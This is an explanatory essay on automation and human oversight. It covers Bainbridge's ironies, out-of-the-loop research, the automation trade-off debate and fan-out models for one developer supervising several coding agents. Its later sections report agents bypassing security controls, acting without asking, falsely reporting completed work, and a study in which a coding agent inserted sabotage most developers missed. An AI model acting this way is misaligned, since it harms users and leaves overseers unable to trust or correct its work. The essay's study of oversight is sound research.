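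Even a person who pays attention may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The monitor also needs expertise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later discussion of Bainbridge's paper, points out that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for.

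The argument applies even when automation works well. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. How quickly people lose skills and which kinds of practice preserve them are separate questions that need their own evidence.

The fourth premise is only partly true for a peer. The engineer writes code every day, so she keeps her programming skill when four agents arrive. She lacks current knowledge of the catalogue, and a good briefing might be most of what she needs. An operator who has only watched for ten years may lack both the skill and the knowledge, and no briefing on the day of an emergency will fix that.

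### Seeing without understanding

Bainbridge explains why we should expect operators to struggle, but not which part of their awareness fails first. Endsley and Kiris examined this in their 1995 paper using a car navigation task. They varied how decisions were divided between a person and an expert system, a program that applies rules meant to capture an expert's knowledge. There were five levels, from least to most automated: the person decided alone, the program offered advice, the program acted if the person agreed, the program acted unless the person vetoed its choice, or the program decided alone.

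The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took and how much they knew about the situation (their situation awareness). Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

The loss was mainly in comprehension. People who had worked with the automation could still report the basic information they had been shown, but they understood less well what it meant for the decision.

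Endsley and Kiris considered that automation might reduce awareness by making people less vigilant or more complacent, by changing the feedback they get, or by turning them from active into passive processors of information. They concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If people had simply stopped looking, they should also have done worse on questions about basic information, but they didn't.

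Route planning illustrates the difference between active and passive processing. When you choose a route yourself, you have to compare distances, traffic and the risk of delay, and by the end you know why the motorway is a bad idea today. You can accept a program's route just by deciding that it looks reasonable, even though you may have read the same traffic report.

This is an inference from a pattern of results, since Endsley and Kiris could not observe the processing directly. If it is right, it matters for shared workspaces, because the engineer could read all thirty messages in the channel, including the one about the price format, and still not realise that the shop was about to undercharge its customers.

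### Which part of the job to automate

Four years later, Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reported an experiment with a finer scale of automation. Thirty students played a simulation in which boxes of various sizes and colours moved towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy.

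The scale had ten levels, which varied who monitored the screen, who generated options, who selected one and who carried it out. These six give an idea of the range:

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
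| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In Kaber and Endsley's (1997) experiment, each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

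While everything was working, people benefited most from help carrying out their decisions. They dealt with more boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plan themselves, than at level 1 or at levels where the computer also helped plan.

Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that joint planning may have overloaded people. Similarly, Bainbridge cites an earlier study by Ephrath in which people with computer advice did worse because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's answer.

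Whether joint planning harms performance depends on the measure. At level 8, which involved joint planning, people dealt with fewer boxes than at levels 2 and 3, but it was also one of the two levels at which the fewest boxes reached the centre. So we shouldn't conclude that people must never plan with machines. If the engineer had planned the currency feature with the planner, she might have completed less of her own work that morning, but she would have been much more likely to hear about the new price format.

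When the computer failed, people recovered better if they had been carrying out actions themselves, one box at a time. They recovered worst after levels 3 and 8, where they had been lining up boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think these people were concentrating on future boxes and paying too little attention to what was happening at the time. Level 3 was among the worst levels for recovery, even though it was among the best while the computer was working. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off holds across experiments.

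The results for situation awareness are harder to reconcile with the 1995 study. Again, only comprehension differed reliably between levels. But this time it was better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where people did not have to select a strategy on their own, than under manual control or at the other levels. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to people having more time to take in the situation when they had less to do.

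At level 8, therefore, comprehension was good but recovery was poor. The researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so this doesn't show that the same person understood the situation and then failed to respond. But the result suggests that knowing a task's priorities isn't enough to recover well if your attention is on the next step when the machine fails. The sample was also small. Each of the 30 students had two failure trials, so there were only six on average for each of the ten levels.

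### The causal chain

According to Endsley and Kiris, less checking, passive processing and changed feedback can each lead to poor awareness, which slows recovery. Loss of skill also slows recovery, because a person may understand a failure but be out of practice at fixing it. No single experiment here tests all of these steps, and the kind of evidence differs from step to step.

The evidence on reduced checking comes mainly from studies in which people have several tasks. In one that Gawron describes, people did a tracking task, managed fuel, and either looked for engine malfunctions themselves or monitored an automated system that did so. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they looked themselves, but fewer than 40% when they monitored the system. Even pilots monitoring the system detected fewer than 60%. In another experiment, the more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its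 failures people detected.

Missed failures alone do not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks may be right to look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and will then miss some of its failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to know how much checking the machine's error rate warranted.

Gawron describes a more direct test of passive processing than the 1995 study. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults on a ship. One required the student to enter values from the affected subsystems, while the other did the whole diagnosis itself. Students with the fully automated system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the systems, the students who had been entering values solved problems in a more structured way. Because both systems gave the same advice, the differences must have come from how the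 students had worked with them, although entering the values may also have made students look more carefully at the readings.

Wickens and Kessel's experiments are the main test of changed feedback, because the people who steered got information from their own movements that the people who watched did not. Feedback also depends on how a machine fails. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped responding, but 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. They missed fewer failures when a caution light came on.

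A machine can also hide a developing problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing power from an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the loss, and the crew did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge advises that in such cases "automatic systems should fail obviously".

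In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman argues that the central problem is not automation itself but machines that work well under normal conditions and give people too little information to take over when conditions change. If he is right, better displays and messages could solve much of the problem without giving people more of the work. But passive processing suggests that a person who plays no part in a decision may not understand it, however well the machine reports it. The second coder's note was accurate and prompt, but it described the new format without connecting it to payments. A better note would have made that connection, which supports Norman, but the engineer would also have made it herself if she had chosen the format.

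Poor awareness may not cause slow recovery. Endsley and Kiris found that the two occurred together, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. The level 8 results in the later experiment also show that better comprehension doesn't always improve recovery.

It is much clearer that recovery takes time. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver who takes over from a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to regain control and as long as 40 seconds to drive steadily. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds.

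A delay matters less when the process can be paused. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap, and relying on people only if they have time to work out what is happening. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but an online shop can suspend orders or restore yesterday's catalogue, which would give the engineer an hour to read the code before she changed anything. She would still have to know that something was wrong, so for her a delay in detecting a failure may do more harm than a delay in recovering from it.

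## Does more automation predict worse recovery from failure?

If people lose track of work that a machine does for them, giving the machine more of the work should make its failures harder to deal with. It should also improve performance while the machine is working. Researchers call this pair of predictions the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

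Under the trade-off, recovery from failure keeps getting worse as the degree of automation rises. This is a stronger claim than the out-of-the-loop decrement, which only compares watching a machine with doing the work. If the trade-off holds, the engineer should find it harder to take over from the second coder, the most automated of her agents, than from the tester, the least automated.

### Eighteen experiments

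The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They found 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0, and by how well people performed, for example when the automation had failed completely and people had to work by hand.

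The experiments used very different tasks and rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers compared only the rank order of the conditions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose the online shop trains three groups of engineers to repair faults. The first group works by hand, the second has a tool that finds the cause, and the third has a tool that also chooses the fix. The shop then switches off the tools and times each group on a new fault. There are three pairs of groups to compare. If the groups take 10, 14 and 20 minutes, the more automated group does worse in every pair, and tau is −1. If they take 10, 8 and 20 minutes, the more automated group does better in one pair and worse in two, so

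τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33

Onnasch and colleagues treated conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. If the first two groups tie and the third is slower than both, a version of tau that allows for ties gives −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

Tau does not measure the size of an effect. Times of 10, 11 and 12 minutes would also give a tau of −1 if the differences were significant. The pooled figures below are averages of the separate taus, so a small experiment counts as much as a large one.

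| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p (one-tailed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is strong. Twelve of the 16 experiments found better performance at higher degrees of automation, three found no trend, and one found the opposite. The evidence that it worsens recovery is weaker, with five of nine experiments finding worse performance at higher degrees. One of the exceptions is Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the moving boxes, which has a tau of .025. People in that experiment recovered worst after levels 3 and 8 out of 10, and tau cannot capture a pattern in which performance falls, rises and falls again.

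The p-values also need some care. Each is the probability of a trend at least as strong as the one observed, in the direction the researchers expected, if degree made no difference. This one-tailed test is defensible because they had a clear prediction, but a two-tailed test would roughly double the values, to .06 for recovery and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05. The workload value looks like an error, because the reported test statistic, −1.284 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11. Six of those experiments found lower workload at higher degrees, four found no trend and two found a strong increase.

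The results for situation awareness are similarly mixed. Five experiments found a loss, four found no change and two found an improvement. Onnasch and colleagues also defined situation awareness broadly, counting both answers to questions about the situation and errors such as following a machine's wrong advice. People can make that error because they are poorly informed or because they trust the machine over what they can see, so these results partly measure automation bias.

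However, the analysis may have missed real effects because it counted every nonsignificant result as a tie. Small experiments often fail to reach significance even when there is a difference.

### Who chooses the action

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for circumstances that make the trade-off stronger. They picked out six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation that helped select an action, and in these the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for recovery. They concluded that there is a critical boundary between automation that helps people understand a situation and automation that selects an action.

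Their explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to work out what is going on, and so remember it better. This fits Endsley and Kiris's conclusion that passive processing reduces comprehension. It also leads to more specific advice than the common recommendation of a "medium" level of automation. If people must be able to take over, designers should keep them involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

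The boundary is plausible, but the −.90 is much less certain than it sounds. Only two of the six experiments supplied a figure for recovery, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and Manzey. The researchers also found the boundary by searching the results afterwards, so it needs a test on new data. In the same search, they found no effect of expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks or the type of display, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed one.

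### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured recovery. It tested air traffic controllers and found no significant effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. Eight crews followed operating procedures by hand and with three levels of help from a computerised procedure system.

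Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. A valve failure left a relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to its next step. The crew was supposed to shut a second valve, the block valve, to stop the leak. Later, a further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

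The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well the crews handled the failure or on their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the trade-off predicts that it would fall.

The operators' own opinions were less favourable to automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that operators experienced more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the procedure system at higher degrees of automation. Both effects were statistically clear.

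The same slides describe an earlier experiment with automated procedures in a French simulator. Automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect recovery, awareness or workload. This is weak evidence that automation does no harm, because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures. In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, but when they analyzed these more closely, they did not find the decline in performance they expected.

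### Was it a fair test?

In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment did not count against them because it tested the wrong kind of failure. The trade-off concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that suddenly shuts down or recommends a wrong step, but the fault in this experiment was in the plant. A system that helps people manage faults might well help them manage this one, so there was no reason to expect more automation to do harm.

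They also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, which left half of the trade-off untested, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in recovery. They thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' ratings, which did fit the trade-off. Finally, they doubted the measure of awareness. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what they need to know in an emergency.

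This last objection is convincing. The experiment does not show that automation improved the crews' awareness of what was happening at the time, so its most surprising result should carry little weight. The finding that automation had no significant effect on recovery is harder to dismiss. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = .78 and p = .70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They could still have missed a smaller one.

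The objection about the valve depends on what counts as a failure of automation, which is not obvious. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated this experiment's null result for task performance under routine performance. By 2020 they were treating it as a result about performance during a failure.

### What counts as a failure of automation

Skraaning and Jamieson took up this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions of automation failure have been either too narrow or too broad to give clear tests of how people respond. Drawing on three aviation incidents, they propose a taxonomy with three kinds of failure:

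- **Elementary failures:** the automation itself breaks, for example because it loses power or contains a programming error.
- **Systemic failures:** the automation works as its designers intended, but the wider system lets it down. A faulty sensor might feed it a false reading, or two automatic systems might work against each other.
- **Interaction breakdowns:** the automation behaves in a way that its users cannot see or understand, such as switching to a mode they do not know about.

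They list mistakes by people and organisations separately, such as switching a system off by accident.

The price error in the online shop is closer to a systemic failure, because it arises from how the catalogue and the payments module fit together. It is not an elementary failure, since the second coder completed its task and its tests passed. If the trade-off covers only elementary failures, it can't be used to predict how the engineer will handle this error. There is also little other research to go on. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures.

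Unlike Wickens and colleagues, Endsley thought the stuck valve was representative of many real failures, but she shared their other objections and added some of her own. The crews met a stuck valve in every condition, so it probably surprised them only the first time. This could hide a real harm from automation, because people often miss the first failure of a reliable machine and are better at catching later ones.

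She also argued that the trade-off is probabilistic, so a few null results cannot refute it. Some of those results were in the predicted direction. In the air traffic study, 20 controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference was not significant (p = .14), so the meta-analysis scored it as zero.

Endsley also considered evidence from outside the laboratory, using 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected. By her count, 58% involved crews who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. These cases show that experienced pilots can lose track of what the automation is doing, with serious consequences. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which crews recovered without trouble, so it can't show whether this happens more often at higher degrees of automation.

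Jamieson and Skraaning replied that repetition had not made the valve problem easy. Some crews never found the solution, others found it late, and all had to deal with other problems at the same time. They also argued that people who use the trade-off to make general predictions must either demonstrate it in realistic work or limit the claim. That seems right even if the trade-off is only probabilistic, because a higher risk of poor recovery should still show up on average once researchers have tested enough skilled people.

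Such a test would also need a sensible way to rank real systems. In a laboratory, the researcher builds each condition and knows which is more automated. A power plant has hundreds of automatic devices that switch on and off as conditions change. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to classify six realistic plant scenarios by counting these devices and timing how long they were active. Different formulas gave different rankings, and the researchers could justify almost any order. Several airlines had a similar problem with policies based on fixed levels of cockpit automation. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not form a single scale, so the airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination.

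### Newer evidence from driving

Research on driving covers many more people and includes studies on real roads. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The paper reports differences in standardised units, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

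Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on (a difference of 0.51). They also spent more time on other activities, such as using a phone, but this difference was smaller (0.28) and came mainly from three simulator samples. On real roads it was 0.11 and not significant.

Workload was almost the same in both modes (0.04). This is a problem for the simplest version of the trade-off, in which automation makes the job easier but recovery harder. Supervising a car may be about as demanding as driving one.

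These results support one step in the causal argument, since drivers who look away more will miss more of what is happening. They do not cover recovery, because Vasta and Biondi excluded studies of takeovers alone. They also compare only two conditions, so they cannot show whether attention keeps falling as the degree of automation rises.

Experience does not necessarily protect people. In two of the on-road studies, drivers who were used to partial automation gave more attention to other activities when it was on. Their experience differs from a nuclear operator's training, and it may mainly teach them that the automation usually works.

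*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University experiment that comes closer to testing recovery. Drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than those driving themselves, and they overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond. The nuclear operators, by contrast, reported more difficulty at higher degrees of automation, although their measured performance did not get worse. People's impressions of how well they are keeping up are therefore a poor substitute for testing them, and the operators' ratings support the trade-off less strongly than Wickens and colleagues suggest.

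### How much to rely on the degree of automation

For trained people in complex work, a higher degree of automation is a reason to check whether they can still recover from a failure, but not a sound basis for predicting how well they will. Laboratory results suggest that recovery is worse on average with more automation, and there are good explanations for why it would be. But there is too little evidence from skilled workers to confirm or rule out this effect among them. Even the laboratory results only rank degrees of automation, so they can't be used to estimate how many extra minutes or errors a failure would cause.

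Whether the person still chooses the actions probably predicts recovery from failure better than small differences in the level of automation do. The direct evidence for this distinction is also thin, but the distinction fits what we know about passive processing. In the shop, the engineer makes no choices about either the cart or the catalogue. The second coder ranks as more automated than the first only because it can run commands without permission, which is a poor reason to expect the engineer to have more trouble with the catalogue. It would be more informative to switch off the agents, give her an afternoon with each module, and measure how long she takes to find a fault.

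## One person supervising many agents

Most experiments on out-of-the-loop performance give each person one automated system to watch, but the engineer works beside four agents. If the shop had her stop writing code and supervise agents full time, how many could she handle?

Robot researchers have a formula for how many robots one person can supervise. It doesn't account for a supervisor failing to notice that an agent has gone wrong, or for one agent's errors spoiling the work of the others, and both matter for a team of coding agents.

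### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents one person can keep usefully busy. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person must then spend on the robot to get it going again. One robot takes up a share IE/(IE + NT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

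FO = (IE + NT)/IE = NT/IE + 1

Suppose each agent runs for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of the engineer's attention. Fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five agents. After she spends five minutes on the first agent, the other four take her 20 minutes, and by then the first needs her again. The formula adds one because, at any moment, four agents are running while she deals with the fifth.

A more autonomous agent does not always raise fan-out, because the time an agent can work alone and the time its user must spend on it affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but takes its instructions in formal logic, which take so much work to write that the gain disappears. With a coding agent, the extra work is more likely to be in reviewing the result. If a new model runs for 40 minutes instead of 20 but produces changes that take 15 minutes to review,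 fan-out falls from five to about 3.7.

The task can also limit how many agents are useful. If a search area contains two targets, a third robot adds nothing, however easy it is to supervise. Likewise, a fourth coder adds nothing if there are only three bugs to fix.

### Robots in a maze

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula on simulated robots that searched a maze. They gave each person 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and measured fan-out as the average number that were active. Early volunteers did not try very hard, so the researchers switched to eight-person races with cash prizes.

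The robots came in three types. The simplest drove towards its goal and stopped at any obstacle. The second bounced off obstacles and kept trying. The third could sense obstacles a short distance away and plan a path around them. In one competition, players had a lower-resolution display and had to scroll to see the whole maze.

| Robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, with scrolling |
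| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off them | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans around them | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The more capable robots had higher fan-outs, as the formula predicts. But the planning robot's fan-out nearly doubled when the maze had fewer obstacles, and fell by about a fifth when the display was worse. So a statement such as "one person can supervise five of these" is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the display. A coding agent that needs little help on a new prototype may need constant help in a ten-year-old codebase.

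The researchers first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by putting a robot in a random place and timing it until it got stuck. These times were consistently too long, because users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter trips when they did not trust it to get around an obstacle. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, account for this in the formula by separating how long a robot can run alone from how long its user thinks it can. They report that the usual models overestimate fan-out because they mix the two.

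Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to see which needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows. If they do, the five minutes in the engineer's example is not fixed, and adding a sixth agent would make the other five slower to supervise.

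### Waiting for the supervisor

The basic formula also assumes that the person turns to each agent as soon as it needs attention, but in practice agents wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) studied this with simulated drones and added waiting time to the model. MIT course slides on that work, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), separate three kinds of waiting. A drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, which the five minutes of attention already cover. It waits in a queue while the operator deals with other drones. It also waits when the operator has not yet responded to the new situation, for example because nobody has noticed it.

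Suppose the engineer's agents spend an average of three minutes in the last two kinds of wait. Adding those minutes to the five minutes of attention gives

FO = 20/(5 + 3) + 1 = 3.5

so she can keep three agents busy and a fourth about half the time.

That is a fall of 30%. Cummings and Mitchell found a 36% fall from lapses in situation awareness alone, in a system that used management by exception, where the automation proceeds unless the operator objects. Management by exception should reduce the time drones spend waiting for or interacting with the operator. It does not help when the operator fails to notice that a drone needs something, and it might make such failures more likely because fewer events require a response.

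The three-minute figure is invented, and the right one depends on the number of agents. With five agents that each need exactly 5 minutes in every 25, the engineer has no slack. If one agent's problem takes ten minutes, every agent behind it in the queue sits idle for longer. A calculation for a busy day will be too optimistic if it uses the average wait from a quiet one.

### Aircraft that keep themselves apart

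The robots in these studies went where people sent them. Air traffic control offers a closer precedent for supervising agents that make their own decisions. Controllers normally tell pilots what course and altitude to fly, to keep aircraft safely apart. Under "free flight", a proposal that researchers studied around 2000, crews would choose their own routes and keep a safe distance from other aircraft. The controller would watch and step in if two aircraft came into conflict.

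*The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001) found that experienced controllers in a simulator took longer to detect conflicts when they only monitored traffic than when they directed it. *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight* (Galster et al., 2001) found that controllers had trouble detecting conflicts between self-separating aircraft when traffic was heavy.

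The first result resembles the advantage that Wickens and Kessel's students had when they steered. Another reason to expect it in air traffic control is that a controller who has just told a pilot to descend knows where that aircraft will be in five minutes, but under free flight has to infer it.

A conflict also involves a pair of aircraft, so it can arise even when each crew is flying well. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts. The shop's price error arose in the same way, since the catalogue and the payments module each worked correctly until one read the other's data. Controllers can see aircraft converging on a radar screen, but a shared code repository has no equivalent display unless somebody builds one.

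### Developers with several coding agents

Some software developers now routinely supervise several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly did this. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Each person's maximum on their own machine was between three and eight, though one person also handed small, separate issues to 20 agents in the cloud.

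The developers had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for a single agent, the gap that fan-out measures. Some had filled it completely. One developer who ran five or six sessions described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". If three sessions keep someone fully occupied, the formula implies that each agent runs for only about twice as long as the person spends attending to it.

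The interviewees also described the waits that Cummings and Mitchell had modelled. Some returned to a session and found that it had been waiting for them to answer a question. Others forgot what they had asked an agent to do. Most split the work so that no two agents edited the same files. One said that when agents did overlap, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

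Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, to reduce these difficulties. It plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session, and shows on one screen which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work, used it for one project and their usual kind of tools for another. They had 20 minutes for six coding tasks. Two needed changes to the same file, two had to be done in order, and two were independent.

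| Measure | Usual tools | ParallelPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents running at the peak | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at the peak. They were also much more likely to say they noticed when an agent needed them. The last two differences were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control, but any improvement was clearly much smaller than the improvement in noticing when an agent needed help.

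The interviews suggest why. A developer who checks each session by hand has to reconstruct what the agent is doing, which refreshes their memory of it. The tool did that reconstruction for them. One participant called the result "giving up my internal representation", and another said they thought less hard. This is close to the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris (1995) blamed for poor comprehension. It also complicates Norman's argument for better feedback, because these developers had better feedback and some felt they understood less.

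The 63% gain was also measured without anyone having to review or merge the agents' code, which is often the slowest part of the job. At the measured rates, a ticket took about 3.7 minutes with the usual tools and 2.2 with ParallelPilot. If each ticket then needed three minutes of review with either set of tools, the gain would shrink to about 27%. Twenty minutes is also too short for anyone to lose track of a project the way the engineer lost track of the catalogue.

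### How developers check the work

How supervisors use their attention matters as much as how many agents they divide it among. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents.

Hardly any of the developers watched an agent while it worked. They agreed on a plan with it beforehand and set restrictions, such as a list of files it must not delete, then reviewed the result afterwards. When they noticed an agent going wrong mid-task, some found it easier to stop and start again than to correct it. They did most of their supervising before and after the task, so they were not much like the operator who monitors a process and takes over by hand.

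This was partly because the developers deliberately gave agents small jobs that finished quickly, which left little to watch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now often work for much longer. If a developer checks only at the end of a long run, an early mistake has more time to affect later work.

Reviewing the result was laborious. The developers had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and an agent that fixed one problem might change something else, so each correction could mean reading everything again. Some did read every line, especially in code that other systems relied on. Others used short cuts:

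- They judged the work by the agent's plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's explanation for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language or library themselves.

Each short cut is reasonable for someone with limited time, but each would have let the shop's price error through. The second coder did the task the planner had set, the tests passed, and a change from 1999 to 19.99 looks harmless to anyone skimming it. A supervisor who did not know the payments module would have had no reason to doubt the change.

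Shortcuts like these reduce interaction effort in the formula and so raise fan-out. By this measure, a developer who stops reading code can supervise more agents, even if more errors get past. Fan-out is only meaningful alongside a standard for the quality of the work. Olsen and Goodrich's standard is a threshold for acceptable performance, but supervisors cannot apply it if they cannot tell when an agent has fallen below it.

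### Serious failures may be the hardest to see

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied which failures users expect to notice. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that had carried out a task in a way the user did not want, and sorted these into 23 types. Then 73 experienced users read short scenarios based on the posts, and each rated five types of failure for how serious and how easy to notice they would be.

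People generally expected the types of agent behavior they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work the agent had not done. Flattery and excessive agreement, by contrast, are visible in the agent's reply, and most people who rated them had encountered them.

These ratings are opinions about scenarios and do not measure what people detect. Each type of failure had only 14 to 17 raters. The ratings of seriousness and ease of noticing may not be independent, since a failure can seem more serious because it would go unseen. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. However, people can only report experiencing failures they noticed at some point, so their confidence may be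 misplaced.

Some behavioural evidence points the same way. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers who worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into their code. Of these, 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Agents that keep running without making progress are a less dramatic failure, but they cause trouble for fan-out in particular. Of the 17 people who rated this failure, 11 had experienced it. When a robot in Olsen and Wood's maze got stuck, it stopped moving, so anyone could see that it needed help. A stuck coding agent still edits files and prints messages. Its neglect time has run out, but nothing on the screen shows this, so the supervisor still counts it as usefully busy.

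### When agents need one another's work

The formula treats each agent as a separate job. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues state in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments* that their predictions for whole teams of robots assume independence. Two agents that edit the same program usually don't meet that assumption, though two robots that search different rooms come close.

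When agents' tasks depend on each other, the supervisor also has to check how their work fits together. Suppose the engineer spends the usual five minutes on each agent, plus one minute comparing its changes with those of each other agent. With three agents, each needs 5 + 2 = 7 minutes, and fan-out is 20/7 + 1, or about 3.9, so she can manage three. With four agents, each needs 8 minutes, and fan-out is 3.5, so she can't manage four. The comparisons reduce her capacity from five agents to three.

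Interdependence between agents also undermines the idea of neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can be moving quickly towards its target and still be heading into a dead end, so its current performance is a poor guide to the outcome. When agents depend on each other, the dead end may be in someone else's work. The second coder was progressing well when it changed the price format. No measure of the coder's own performance would have given the engineer a reason to check on it for another hour, and in that hour the other agents might have built more code on the new format.

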